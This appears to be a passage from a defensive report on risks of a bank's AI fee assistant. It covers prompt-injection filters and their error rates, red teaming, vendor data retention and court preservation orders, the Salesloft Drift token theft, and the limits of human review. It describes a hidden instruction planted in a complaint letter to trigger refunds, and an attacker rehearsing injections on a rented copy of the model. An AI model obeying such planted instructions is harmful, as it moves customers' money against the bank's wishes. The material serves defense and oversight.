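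This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which is doubtful. If 200 customers upload identical copies of the template complaint letter with the hidden instruction, the classifier will normally give every copy the same score, so there is a 99% chance that it stops all 200 and a 1% chance that it stops none. The expected number of successful attacks is still two, but a bank would prepare differently for a rare day with 200 of them, with a daily limit on refunds and a way to search recent uploads for a particular text.

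An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The bank can suspend an account after several flagged messages, which may leave him with five attempts instead of 200. Suspension works less well if he practises elsewhere. He can rent the same language model that the bank uses, guess roughly what its instructions are, and upload his letter only when it works reliably on his own copy. He still can't practise against a filter that the bank built and keeps private, which is a modest reason to have one.

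### Why most alerts are false

Filters also make mistakes about honest customers. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks while raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary messages. In a million messages there are 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary messages. The filter flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the others, so the share of alerts that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

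Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when only about one input in 10,000 is an attack, because a small error rate on the many harmless inputs produces more alerts than the attacks do. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

At 50,000 messages a week, the bank would get about 505 alerts, five of them for real attacks. If an employee spent two minutes on each, the review would take nearly 17 hours, almost all of it spent on messages from annoyed customers who had done nothing wrong. The employee would soon learn to expect a false alarm. Blocking flagged messages automatically would save that time but turn away about 500 honest customers a week. Some of them will be quoting a legal letter or writing in capitals about a bereavement, and a classifier may flag such messages because they are unusual.

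The bank can make the alerts more useful by applying the filter where attacks are more common, such as to files with invisible text, which few honest customers upload. If one such file in 100 were an attack, the same filter would be right in half its alerts. The software could also withdraw the refund tool for the rest of the conversation and pass any refund to staff, instead of blocking the message. A false alarm then delays an honest customer only briefly, so the bank can tolerate a filter that raises quite a lot of false alarms.

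### What red teaming before release can show

A red team that gets a refund sent to the wrong account even once has proved that the flaw exists. The team can also find out whether the payment software refuses such a request, whether an alert goes off and how long staff take to react. If it attacks the old and new versions of the application with equal effort, it can tell the bank which is harder to break.

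Failure to break in proves much less. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but by the rule of thumb for error-free tests, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3%. That bound applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. A bank testing for false answers can draw its questions from real conversations and expect next month's to be similar, whereas an attacker will deliberately choose something the test left out.

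The result also depends on who attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider human testers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but these testers are expensive and vary in skill. Gray Swan addresses this by running public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, report on a large competition on indirect injection. A community bank could not organise a competition of that kind to test a fee assistant.

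The provider has already tested the model, so the bank can concentrate on what it added, such as its refund tool, which the provider's system card can't cover. The bank's team might hide instructions in each type of file that customers can upload, in a document that the search step retrieves, and in the notes on a customer's account. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in coding to 78.6% in tasks on a computer screen, so a bank that relies on a figure from one setting could be badly wrong about another.

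There seems to be no agreed interval for repeating these tests. Google tests continuously. It keeps finding and cataloguing new attacks on its office software, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs against past, current and future versions of the model. A bank can copy the cheaper part of this by saving every attack that ever worked and rerunning them all automatically after each change, including changes to the standing instructions. This catches old faults that return, but because the saved attacks don't adapt, it will gradually stop finding anything.

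Human testers should try new attacks before launch and again whenever the application gets a new model version, tool or type of file. If the application can move money, it would be sensible to test it every six months as well, even if nothing has changed, because attackers' methods improve. The six-month interval is a judgement, and a bank whose last test found three serious flaws should test again sooner.

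### The case for imperfect filters

Some security engineers think filters and model training are almost pointless against prompt injection because an attacker needs only one success. They argue that a defence that stops 99% of attempts would be unacceptable anywhere else in computer security. Parameterised queries, for example, stop every SQL injection when programmers use them properly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

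The comparison is fair, but banks already use many controls that fail the same standard, such as card fraud systems, which miss some fraud every day. Most people who try to trick a bank's chatbot are probably bored customers pasting something they found online, and a well-trained model with an ordinary classifier will stop nearly all of them. Google argues that layered defenses force the remaining attackers into methods that are "either more easily identified or demand greater resources". SecurityWeek likewise describes the realistic aim of security as making attacks harder and more costly.

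Filters can also warn the bank of an attack, and several alerts in one conversation are much stronger evidence than a single alert. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, each conversation has ten messages, and the filter has the same error rates as before. An honest customer will trigger three or more alerts in only about one in 8,800 conversations, while an attacker who makes ten attempts almost certainly will. The chance that a conversation with three alerts is an attack is therefore about 47%, compared with 1% for one alert. The true figure will be lower, because an honest customer who triggers the filter once is likely to trigger it again with the same phrasing, but it is still high enough to justify a two-minute review by an employee.

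This helps most with direct attacks, where the bank knows which customer was logged in. With the template letter, the alert identifies a victim rather than the attacker, who is a stranger with a website. The bank can at least block the same text in other uploads and warn customers who already sent it.

Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much each successful attack costs. Suppose 20 of 10,000 attempts (0.2%) get past a filter. If the payment software only lets the assistant reverse a $35 fee to the account that paid it, those 20 attacks cost the bank $700. If the assistant can wire $1 million, they cost $20 million. Blocking 99.98% of attempts instead of 99.8% would still leave an expected loss of $2 million, so a bank that wants to offer such a tool needs a control that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

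## Whether contracts and data controls contain third-party exposure

Several other companies may hold copies of what customers typed into the fee assistant. An attacker who wants that data can break into one of those companies instead of manipulating the assistant. A court can also order one of them to keep the data or hand it over.

Supporters of extending existing risk management would handle third-party exposure through vendor management. The bank would check each company before signing, use the contract to limit what the company may do with the data, and review the company regularly, as it already does with its card processor. Security engineers would rather keep the data from reaching these companies at all.

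### Where one message goes

Suppose the bank bought its chat window from a software vendor, whose program calls a language model run by another company. A customer types: "I'm Maria Lopez, account 44170923. You charged me $35 the week my husband died. Can I have it back?"

The vendor's server saves her message in the conversation history. To search the bank's policies, it converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar numbers. It then sends the message, the passages and the standing instructions to the model provider, which generates a reply and may log both the input and the reply. The vendor and the provider probably rent servers from a cloud host, and they may use subcontractors for jobs such as tracking software errors.

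The table shows who has a copy. The periods for the provider's logs come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and apply to its API, the service for businesses that build their own applications. The other periods depend on contracts and settings.

| Where the message is | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Application vendor's conversation history | The vendor's support staff and engineers, and any connected program with permission | Until the bank or the vendor deletes it, which may take years |
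| Model provider's logs | Authorised staff, including any who review conversations flagged for abuse | Up to 30 days; no log with zero retention; longer if the law requires it |
| Cloud host's disks and backups | The host's administrators, if they can also get the encryption keys | As long as the vendor or provider stores it, plus the life of the backups |
| Stored embeddings, often with the text beside them | Anyone who can query the database | Until somebody remembers to delete them |
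| Subcontractors' error reports and support tickets | The subcontractors' staff | Whatever their own contracts allow, which the bank may never have seen |
| The bank's own logs | Auditors, engineers and the staff who grade replies | Whatever the bank decides |

A zero-retention agreement with the model provider removes only one of these copies. Embeddings need more protection than they usually get, because researchers have recovered short texts from them almost word for word. The bank should restrict access to embeddings and delete them as if they were the messages themselves.

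The retention period largely determines how much a thief can take. At 50,000 messages a week, a company that deletes messages after 30 days holds about 214,000 of them at any time, while one that keeps them for two years holds 5.2 million.

### No-training and zero-retention terms

Under a no-training term, the provider promises not to train its models on the bank's data. This addresses the concern that a future model might repeat Maria Lopez's details to a stranger. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default, while consumers had to use a setting to control whether their data was used. But a provider can keep a no-training promise and still store her message. McQuillen, Burrett and Potter (2025) warn in a law firm briefing, *Two sides of Generative AI risk management*, that logging, accidental sharing and internal vulnerabilities remain risks even when a provider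 doesn't train on inputs.

Zero retention is stronger because it leaves nothing in the provider's logs to steal or hand over. It may not cover every feature, because the provider has to keep some data to store files or remember earlier conversations. The bank also can't inspect the provider's servers to confirm that it has kept nothing. The bank should save a copy of the terms in force when it signs, find out whether the vendor's account with the provider has zero retention, and check both again at each renewal.

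OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise had an exception for data that the law required it to keep. The exception became relevant on 13 May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order included logs that users had asked OpenAI to erase, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan). A few days later, the judge refused to narrow the order.

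The order covered API customers without zero retention and most ChatGPT subscriptions, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. A fee assistant on an ordinary API contract would therefore have lost its 30-day retention limit. A message sent on 14 April would still have been in the logs on 13 May, a day before its deletion date, and OpenAI would then have had to keep it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. The agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required further preservation for certain listed accounts. In late October, OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. If a bank had promised customers that their data would be deleted within 30 days, that promise would have been false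 for months, although neither the bank nor OpenAI had broken a contract.

In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Three safeguards satisfied Judge Wang on privacy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026): a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the logs. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

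Customers with zero retention were unaffected by the 2025 court order, which is fairly good evidence for that control. Ordinary retention clauses offer less protection because they limit only what a provider may choose to do and can't override a court.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

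In August 2025 an attacker who had stolen these tokens used them to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

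The internet security company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed report on its own data breach. An attacker entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying what was there, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had put passwords or keys in those cases, although Cloudflare doesn't ask them to. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

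Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August and told Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare told its affected customers on 2 September. A stricter contract could have shortened Salesloft's three-day delay, which would have helped because stolen keys are most dangerous before their owners replace them. But even a notice on 20 August would have come three days after the data was taken.

The model provider's terms would not have helped either. The attacker didn't need the language model or its logs, because the chat tool's access to customer records was enough. Even if a bank had a zero-retention agreement with its model provider, the same conversations could still be exposed through the chat tool.

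Least privilege would probably have helped more. If the fee assistant's vendor only needs to open new support cases, its token shouldn't allow it to export old ones. Cloudflare also recommends accepting a token only from known internet addresses and watching for large exports. An alarm that a person reads the next morning is too slow for a three-minute theft, so the software should block the export automatically.

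### Redaction and tokenisation

Redaction software removes personal details before a message leaves the bank. Account numbers are fairly easy to detect because they follow a pattern, but names are harder, and customers make spelling mistakes. If a tenth of 50,000 weekly messages contain a name or an account number and the software catches 99% of them, 50 messages still get through each week.

Tokenisation replaces each detail with a stand-in and keeps the matching list inside the bank. These tokens are unrelated to access tokens or the word fragments a language model reads. Maria Lopez's message becomes "I'm PERSON-1, account ACCT-1." The model can use "ACCT-1" in its reply, and the bank's software puts the real number back before she sees it. This suits the fee assistant because the model needs a consistent way to refer to the account number but never needs the number itself.

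The stand-ins for account numbers should be random. If they come from a standard public formula that always gives the same result for the same number, a thief can run all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers through it in seconds and find the match.

Even perfect tokenisation would leave a customer's sentence such as "You charged me $35 the week my husband died" intact. In a small town, that sentence and a date may identify her. If the software also removed the mention of his death, the assistant couldn't tell her about the bank's bereavement policy. The 20 million ChatGPT logs have the same weakness, since people mention details of their lives that can identify them even without names and numbers.

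The bank also has to redact messages in its own system, before they reach the vendor. If the vendor's server receives the original message and redacts it only before calling the model, the vendor's conversation history still contains the unredacted text.

### Retrieval permissions, regions and logs

Access filtering controls which documents the search step can pass to the model. When an employee asks an internal assistant a question, the software should search only the documents she is allowed to open. McQuillen and colleagues warn that broad permissions can expose personnel records or financial forecasts in an assistant's replies. Telling the model to keep such files secret is a poor substitute for filtering, because the files are already in its input.

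Filtering relies on accurate permissions, but many organisations have old, forgotten folders that everyone can open, and a good search tool will find them. The database of embeddings also needs updating whenever somebody loses access to a document. Filtering doesn't prevent attacks like EchoLeak, where the employee was entitled to read the files, and it doesn't stop the provider from receiving every passage that the search selects.

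With regional processing, the provider handles the bank's data only in a chosen country or region. This can help the bank comply with local privacy law. Location also mattered in the OpenAI case, though European data became exempt only after several months. A US provider may still have to produce data stored abroad, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data the company controls, wherever the server is. The bank should also ask where the provider's support staff work, since an engineer in another country may be able to read data stored in the region.

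Logs are harder to limit because the bank needs the full conversation to grade replies, investigate attacks and defend itself against discrimination claims years later. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor and the provider to keep as little as possible while the bank stores one complete copy that few people can open. The bank may also receive its own preservation order. Maatman and colleagues recommend building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, so that a lawsuit about one product doesn't force the company to keep everything.

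### Hosting an open-weight model

The bank can remove the model provider from the chain by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Maria Lopez's message then goes to a server that the bank controls. The model also stays the same until the bank changes it, which prevents silent updates.

In exchange, the bank has to secure the server, install fixes and add its own filters. If it rents the server, the cloud host remains a third party, and if it keeps the vendor's chat window, the vendor does too. The strongest models are often available only from their developers, but the bank doesn't need the strongest model to explain a $35 fee.

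Cost is the main obstacle to private hosting for a small bank. Suppose a suitable server rents for $10 an hour and the bank needs two, in case one fails. The servers would cost about $175,000 a year, before staff. If a hosted model costs one cent per message, 50,000 messages a week would cost $26,000 a year. The bank would need nearly seven times as many messages to break even, assuming two servers could handle them. Private hosting therefore makes more sense for a large bank, or for one that can share the servers among many applications.

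### Staff who use their own tools

A bank can control every approved application and still lose data when an employee pastes a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account. McQuillen and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft report in which 78% of people who used AI brought their own tools to work. Microsoft sells the approved alternative, so it had some interest in the finding, and the figure excludes staff who don't use AI, but the practice was clearly common.

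Exposure can depend heavily on the type of account. In the summer of 2025, the preservation order covered a letter pasted into a personal ChatGPT account but not the same letter pasted into the bank's ChatGPT Enterprise account.

The bank can block known chatbot sites on its network and use data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for things like account numbers. Neither works when an employee photographs the screen with a personal phone. An approved tool that is good enough to use will probably prevent more leaks than a ban, because most people who paste a letter into a chatbot are only trying to finish their work.

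A vendor may add an AI feature to software the bank bought years ago, and customer data may start flowing to a model provider after a routine update. Fintech News Singapore describes this as one way unapproved AI enters an organisation, and notes that many contracts do not require the vendor to disclose it.

### Who answers for a vendor's AI

In Singapore, MAS's October 2026 guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for any AI used in their services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). *Singapore*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the earlier draft, adds that using open-source models doesn't reduce this accountability.

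According to *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026), MAS also expected banks, under the draft, to test the product with their own data, test further where the vendor discloses too little, assess the supply chain, and plan for a provider's failure. Contracts should include audit rights and require the vendor to tell the bank when it introduces AI.

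ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asian finance, objected to parts of this, arguing that providers should stay accountable for what they control. It also wanted the rules to cover only AI that an institution buys, because almost every supplier will soon use some AI in the background.

ASIFMA's second argument is stronger, because a bank can hardly run a risk assessment on the writing assistant that its printing company uses for emails. Its first argument would leave Maria Lopez in a bad position. She has no contract with the model provider and may not know it exists, whereas the bank chose the provider and can stop using it. Cloudflare took the same view of its own loss, writing that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use".

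### Silent updates, concentration and exit

A provider can change a model's behaviour by retraining it or adjusting its filters, and the bank may learn of this only from complaints. ASIFMA told MAS that its members were worried about frequent changes to third-party AI without notice. The bank can ask for a fixed version and for notice of material changes. It can also run the same 200 test questions every night. If about three answers normally change in meaning from one night to the next and 25 change one night, the provider has probably altered something, even if its release notes don't mention it.

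A bank can rely on a few providers without noticing, because its vendors may all call the same model. Suppose its main provider and its backup are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If both run on one cloud host that fails 0.1% of the time, that rises to about nine hours. The bank should therefore ask each vendor which model and host it uses before counting it as a backup.

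When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, every customer's connection stopped working at once. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. This was the right decision, but businesses that relied on the connection had no time to prepare.

An exit plan for the fee assistant should assume a similar day. The bank needs its own copies of the standing instructions, policy documents, test questions and conversation records. Embeddings from one model don't work with another, so the bank also has to keep the original text and convert it again if it changes providers. It should run its tests on the backup model in advance and decide what customers will see during the switch, perhaps the simple search box that validators compared with the assistant. It also has to cancel the old vendor's access tokens, which is easy to forget when a contract ends quietly.

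### When a provider won't negotiate

A community bank has little influence over a large model provider, which may offer it the same terms as everyone else and decline to share test results. The MindForge consortium, 24 financial and technology organisations brought together by MAS, addresses this problem in a handbook, part of the toolkit announced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook suggests testing the product independently, relying on an outside auditor, or accepting an indemnity, a promise to pay certain costs if something goes wrong. The table adds two technical substitutes and shows what each option does not cover.

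| What the provider won't supply | What the bank can do instead | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Put its own questions to the product | How the product handles questions that nobody tested |
| Details of its security | Ask for an independent auditor's report | Whether the controls still work after the audit |
| Sources of its training data | Accept an indemnity against copyright claims | What the data contain |
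| Notice of updates | Fix the version and test every night | What changed, and why |
| A promise to delete data | Redact messages, or host a model privately | Whether the provider deletes what it does receive |

The indemnity is the weakest of these safeguards, because it pays only after the harm and can't restore customers' trust. Testing is the most useful for judging the quality of answers, but it can't replace a missing retention term, because a model's answers won't show a bank whether the provider has erased old logs.

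The handbook also includes the AI Card, a standard form on which vendors disclose a product's intended use, limitations, monitoring and training data. Vendors can complete one form more easily than a different questionnaire from every customer. For cases where disclosure is incomplete, Fintech News Singapore suggests a one-page policy stating which substitutes the institution will accept and who approves the product. It also expects most vendors to agree to a notice clause if asked. That seems optimistic, because ASIFMA's members, which include large banks, still complain of changes without notice.

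A small bank does have some options that don't require negotiation. It can pick a provider whose standard business terms include zero retention, or share the cost of an assessment with other banks that use the same vendor. If neither is possible, it can send the provider less data. The assistant could explain the fee schedule without requiring a login, and pass customers like Maria Lopez to an employee as soon as they ask about their own accounts. Some customers will type their account numbers anyway, so even this version needs redaction.

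## Whether human review catches what other controls miss

Many of the controls for the fee assistant rely on review by an employee. Validators have staff grade a sample of answers, experts approve risky outputs under the Singapore handbook, and Meta lets an agent combine all three dangerous properties if a person approves its actions. These controls work only if the employee notices a problem and can do something about it.

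In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, a paper hosted by the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre, Breeden (2025) calls reliance on a human in the loop "one of the great fallacies" in current discussions. Breeden, who heads an analytics company and an association of model risk managers, argues that people lose attention while monitoring a system, miss rare errors and defer to automated advice, and that organisations are reluctant to switch off a failing system. Decades of experiments support the first three claims, although few of them involved reading text. The claim about organisations rests mostly on argument.

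### Approving and supervising

An employee in the loop approves each answer or refund and can stop an error before it reaches the customer. An employee on the loop monitors some conversations and overall metrics while the answers go out, so she can only limit the damage an error causes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noticing a problem (monitoring) from acting on it (intervention). An overseer can be good at one but unable to do the other. The table shows what an employee would need in each role.

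| Need | Approving each answer or refund | Supervising the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to read the answer and the policy behind it | Enough warning to act before an error reaches many customers |
| Information | The customer's question, her fee record and the current policy | Error rates by subject, complaints and unusual refunds |
| Authority | Power to change or refuse it | Power to suspend a tool or the whole assistant |
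| Competence | Knowledge of the bank's fees and customers' rights | Knowledge of how the assistant fails and what happens when it stops |

Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the ability to override a system "without fear of repercussions". An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour doesn't really have that ability. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

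The main trial court in Los Angeles shows how much time matters to human review, even without AI. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 such requests. The court had granted all of them, including six with major defects that should have prevented approval.

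### Wandering attention and rare errors

People detect fewer problems the longer they monitor, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Breeden cites a review of research on air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, which found that the decline was steeper when the workload was high. Boredom and mental fatigue may both contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. An employee's attention has probably also wandered by the time she reads her three-hundredth correct answer about overdrafts.

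People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When a bank makes its assistant more accurate, its reviewers will therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. If those rates applied to 10,000 answers, cutting the error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce total errors fiftyfold, from 5,000 to 100, but missed errors only about twelvefold, from 350 to 30.

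*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they required more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

This is partly rational. Suppose a fraction p of answers are wrong. To minimise the expected cost of her mistakes, a reviewer should flag an answer only if what she sees is more than

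(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed error)

times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. If both mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 99 when 1% are. If a missed error costs 99 times as much as a needless second look, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1. A bank should therefore tell reviewers that it expects many false alarms. A manager who complains about needless referrals will teach them to miss errors.

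Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so experience doesn't seem to help much. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated. All of this research concerns visual search, and a wrong sentence about fees doesn't stand out visually the way a knife in a suitcase does.

In a setting closer to a bank's, *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. About a quarter of the assessments they checked were wrong, so they can't have missed so many errors because errors were rare.

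### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice and discount evidence against it. In the clearest experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A bank's staff could come to trust a fee assistant in the same way after it passes a month of spot checks.

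Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then could revise the answer after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

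The most important cases for a bank are those in which the physician was right and the model was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when no source seemed to support the model, but only 8 out of 23 times when one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been about harder questions. Still, the physicians had already written down their own answers, so the popular precaution of having reviewers answer first isn't enough.

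A reviewer may not remove bias either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. The EU AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, but this awareness won't help an employee who has no time to check it.

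The bank can at least tell the reviewer the real error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model check briefs that each contained nine financial figures. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may react less sharply, but a vendor's optimistic accuracy claim could plausibly affect them in a similar way.

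### Reluctance to switch a system off

Breeden argues that a bank without a backup will keep using a system well after it knows the system is failing. He offers no experiment, but the incentives are easy to see. If the bank has moved its call-centre staff to other jobs, switching off the fee assistant leaves thousands of customers without an answer that afternoon. The harm from leaving it on is uncertain, and customers bear much of it.

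People also don't always act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* usually agreed less with wrong assessments than with correct ones, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct assessment. Switching off a bank's assistant is a much harder decision than changing a rating, so reviewers there may be even less likely to act.

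Breeden recommends setting the shutdown limits in advance and keeping a simpler system running for a small share of the work. The bank could send 2% of customers to the plain search box every day, so that staff know it works. If the error rate on customers' rights passed the agreed limit, software could suspend the assistant, and a manager would have to justify turning it back on.

### Thirty errors a day

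Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 70% of the errors will still let 30 reach customers. If she did only as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, 56 errors would reach customers, and she would also delay 990 correct answers.

If a bank's system produces about 10,000 answers a day, reading all of them at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 48 people working seven hours each. Most banks would therefore review a sample.

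The table compares several ways to do this, using illustrative catch rates. It assumes that 20 of the 100 errors are serious, such as wrongly denying someone's right to dispute a charge, and that the riskiest tenth of answers contains 60 of the errors, 18 of them serious.

| What reviewers read | Errors found in what they read | Staff hours | Errors that pass | Serious errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
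| Every answer | 70% | 333 | 30 | 6 |
| A random tenth | 70% | 33 | 93 | 19 |
| The riskiest tenth | 70% | 33 | 58 | 7 |
| The riskiest tenth, with planted errors | 75% | 35 | 55 | 7 |
| The riskiest tenth, with evidence beside each answer | 80% | 33 | 52 | 6 |
| The riskiest tenth, with rotation | 82% | 33 | 51 | 5 |
| The riskiest tenth, with all three | 90% | 35 | 46 | 4 |

**Sampling by risk** makes the largest difference. Reading the riskiest tenth of outputs stops nearly as many serious errors as reading everything. But even a perfect reviewer would miss 40 errors because they fall outside that tenth. As *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

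The bank can select answers for human review by subject, and Breeden suggests adding a second language model. Staff write a list of statements that must be true of any acceptable answer, the model checks each answer against the list, and a person reads the doubtful ones. Several models may catch more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, though Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase with more reviewers.

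Reviewers should still read some unflagged answers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of the rest.

**Planted errors** are the only item in the table that also measures the catch rate. Without them, a bank that finds 70 errors can't tell whether there were 100 or 200. If it adds 50 wrong answers a day to the review queue and reviewers find 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 points, and after five days at that rate the margin falls to about 6 points. Software has to remove the planted answers before any customer sees them. Some of the planted answers should leave out a condition instead of stating something false, because the seven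 errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were all omissions.

Reviewers can also practice on planted errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. The bank could start each shift with ten minutes of practice in which half the answers are wrong, and tell reviewers at once how they did. It shouldn't give the same instant feedback in the ordinary queue, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more reluctant to report rare targets.

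**Evidence beside each answer** saves the reviewer from searching for the policy. In a trial with 66 law students, Worledge and colleagues gave some of them an AI assistant that checked each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passage. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but still accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The unaided group had no AI, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the quotations.

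The physicians' experience suggests that the choice of evidence shown to reviewers matters. Seeing only the sentence the assistant cited may persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. The bank should show the whole current policy paragraph, with its exceptions and date.

**Rotation** limits how long anyone spends in the queue. For example, a reviewer might find 82% of errors in her first half hour and 66% in the next hour and a half, an average of 70% over the two hours. If she switched to other work every half hour and came back fresh, she would stay at 82%. Breeden's sources support breaks in general, but the best interval for reading chatbot answers is a guess. The bank can find it by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch early and late in a shift.

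Lijo also works out when checking a type of answer stops being worthwhile. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, R minutes to fix it, and c minutes to deal with it later if nobody does, checking pays only when the error rate is above

κ/(c − R).

If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, or 600 to deal with later, the limit on the error rate is about 0.85%. The bank would need to check 352 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit. A serious subject needs far more checks, because its errors take longer to deal with later, which lowers the limit.

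### Accountability and redress

Even a reviewer who misses many errors can explain a decision for the bank and change it for a customer. People seem to value this for its own sake. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 US job seekers choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Giving a human the final decision made a system about 27 percentage points more likely to be chosen, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% did. A right to have a human review a rejection added about 16 points, and this effect was no larger when the system made more mistakes.

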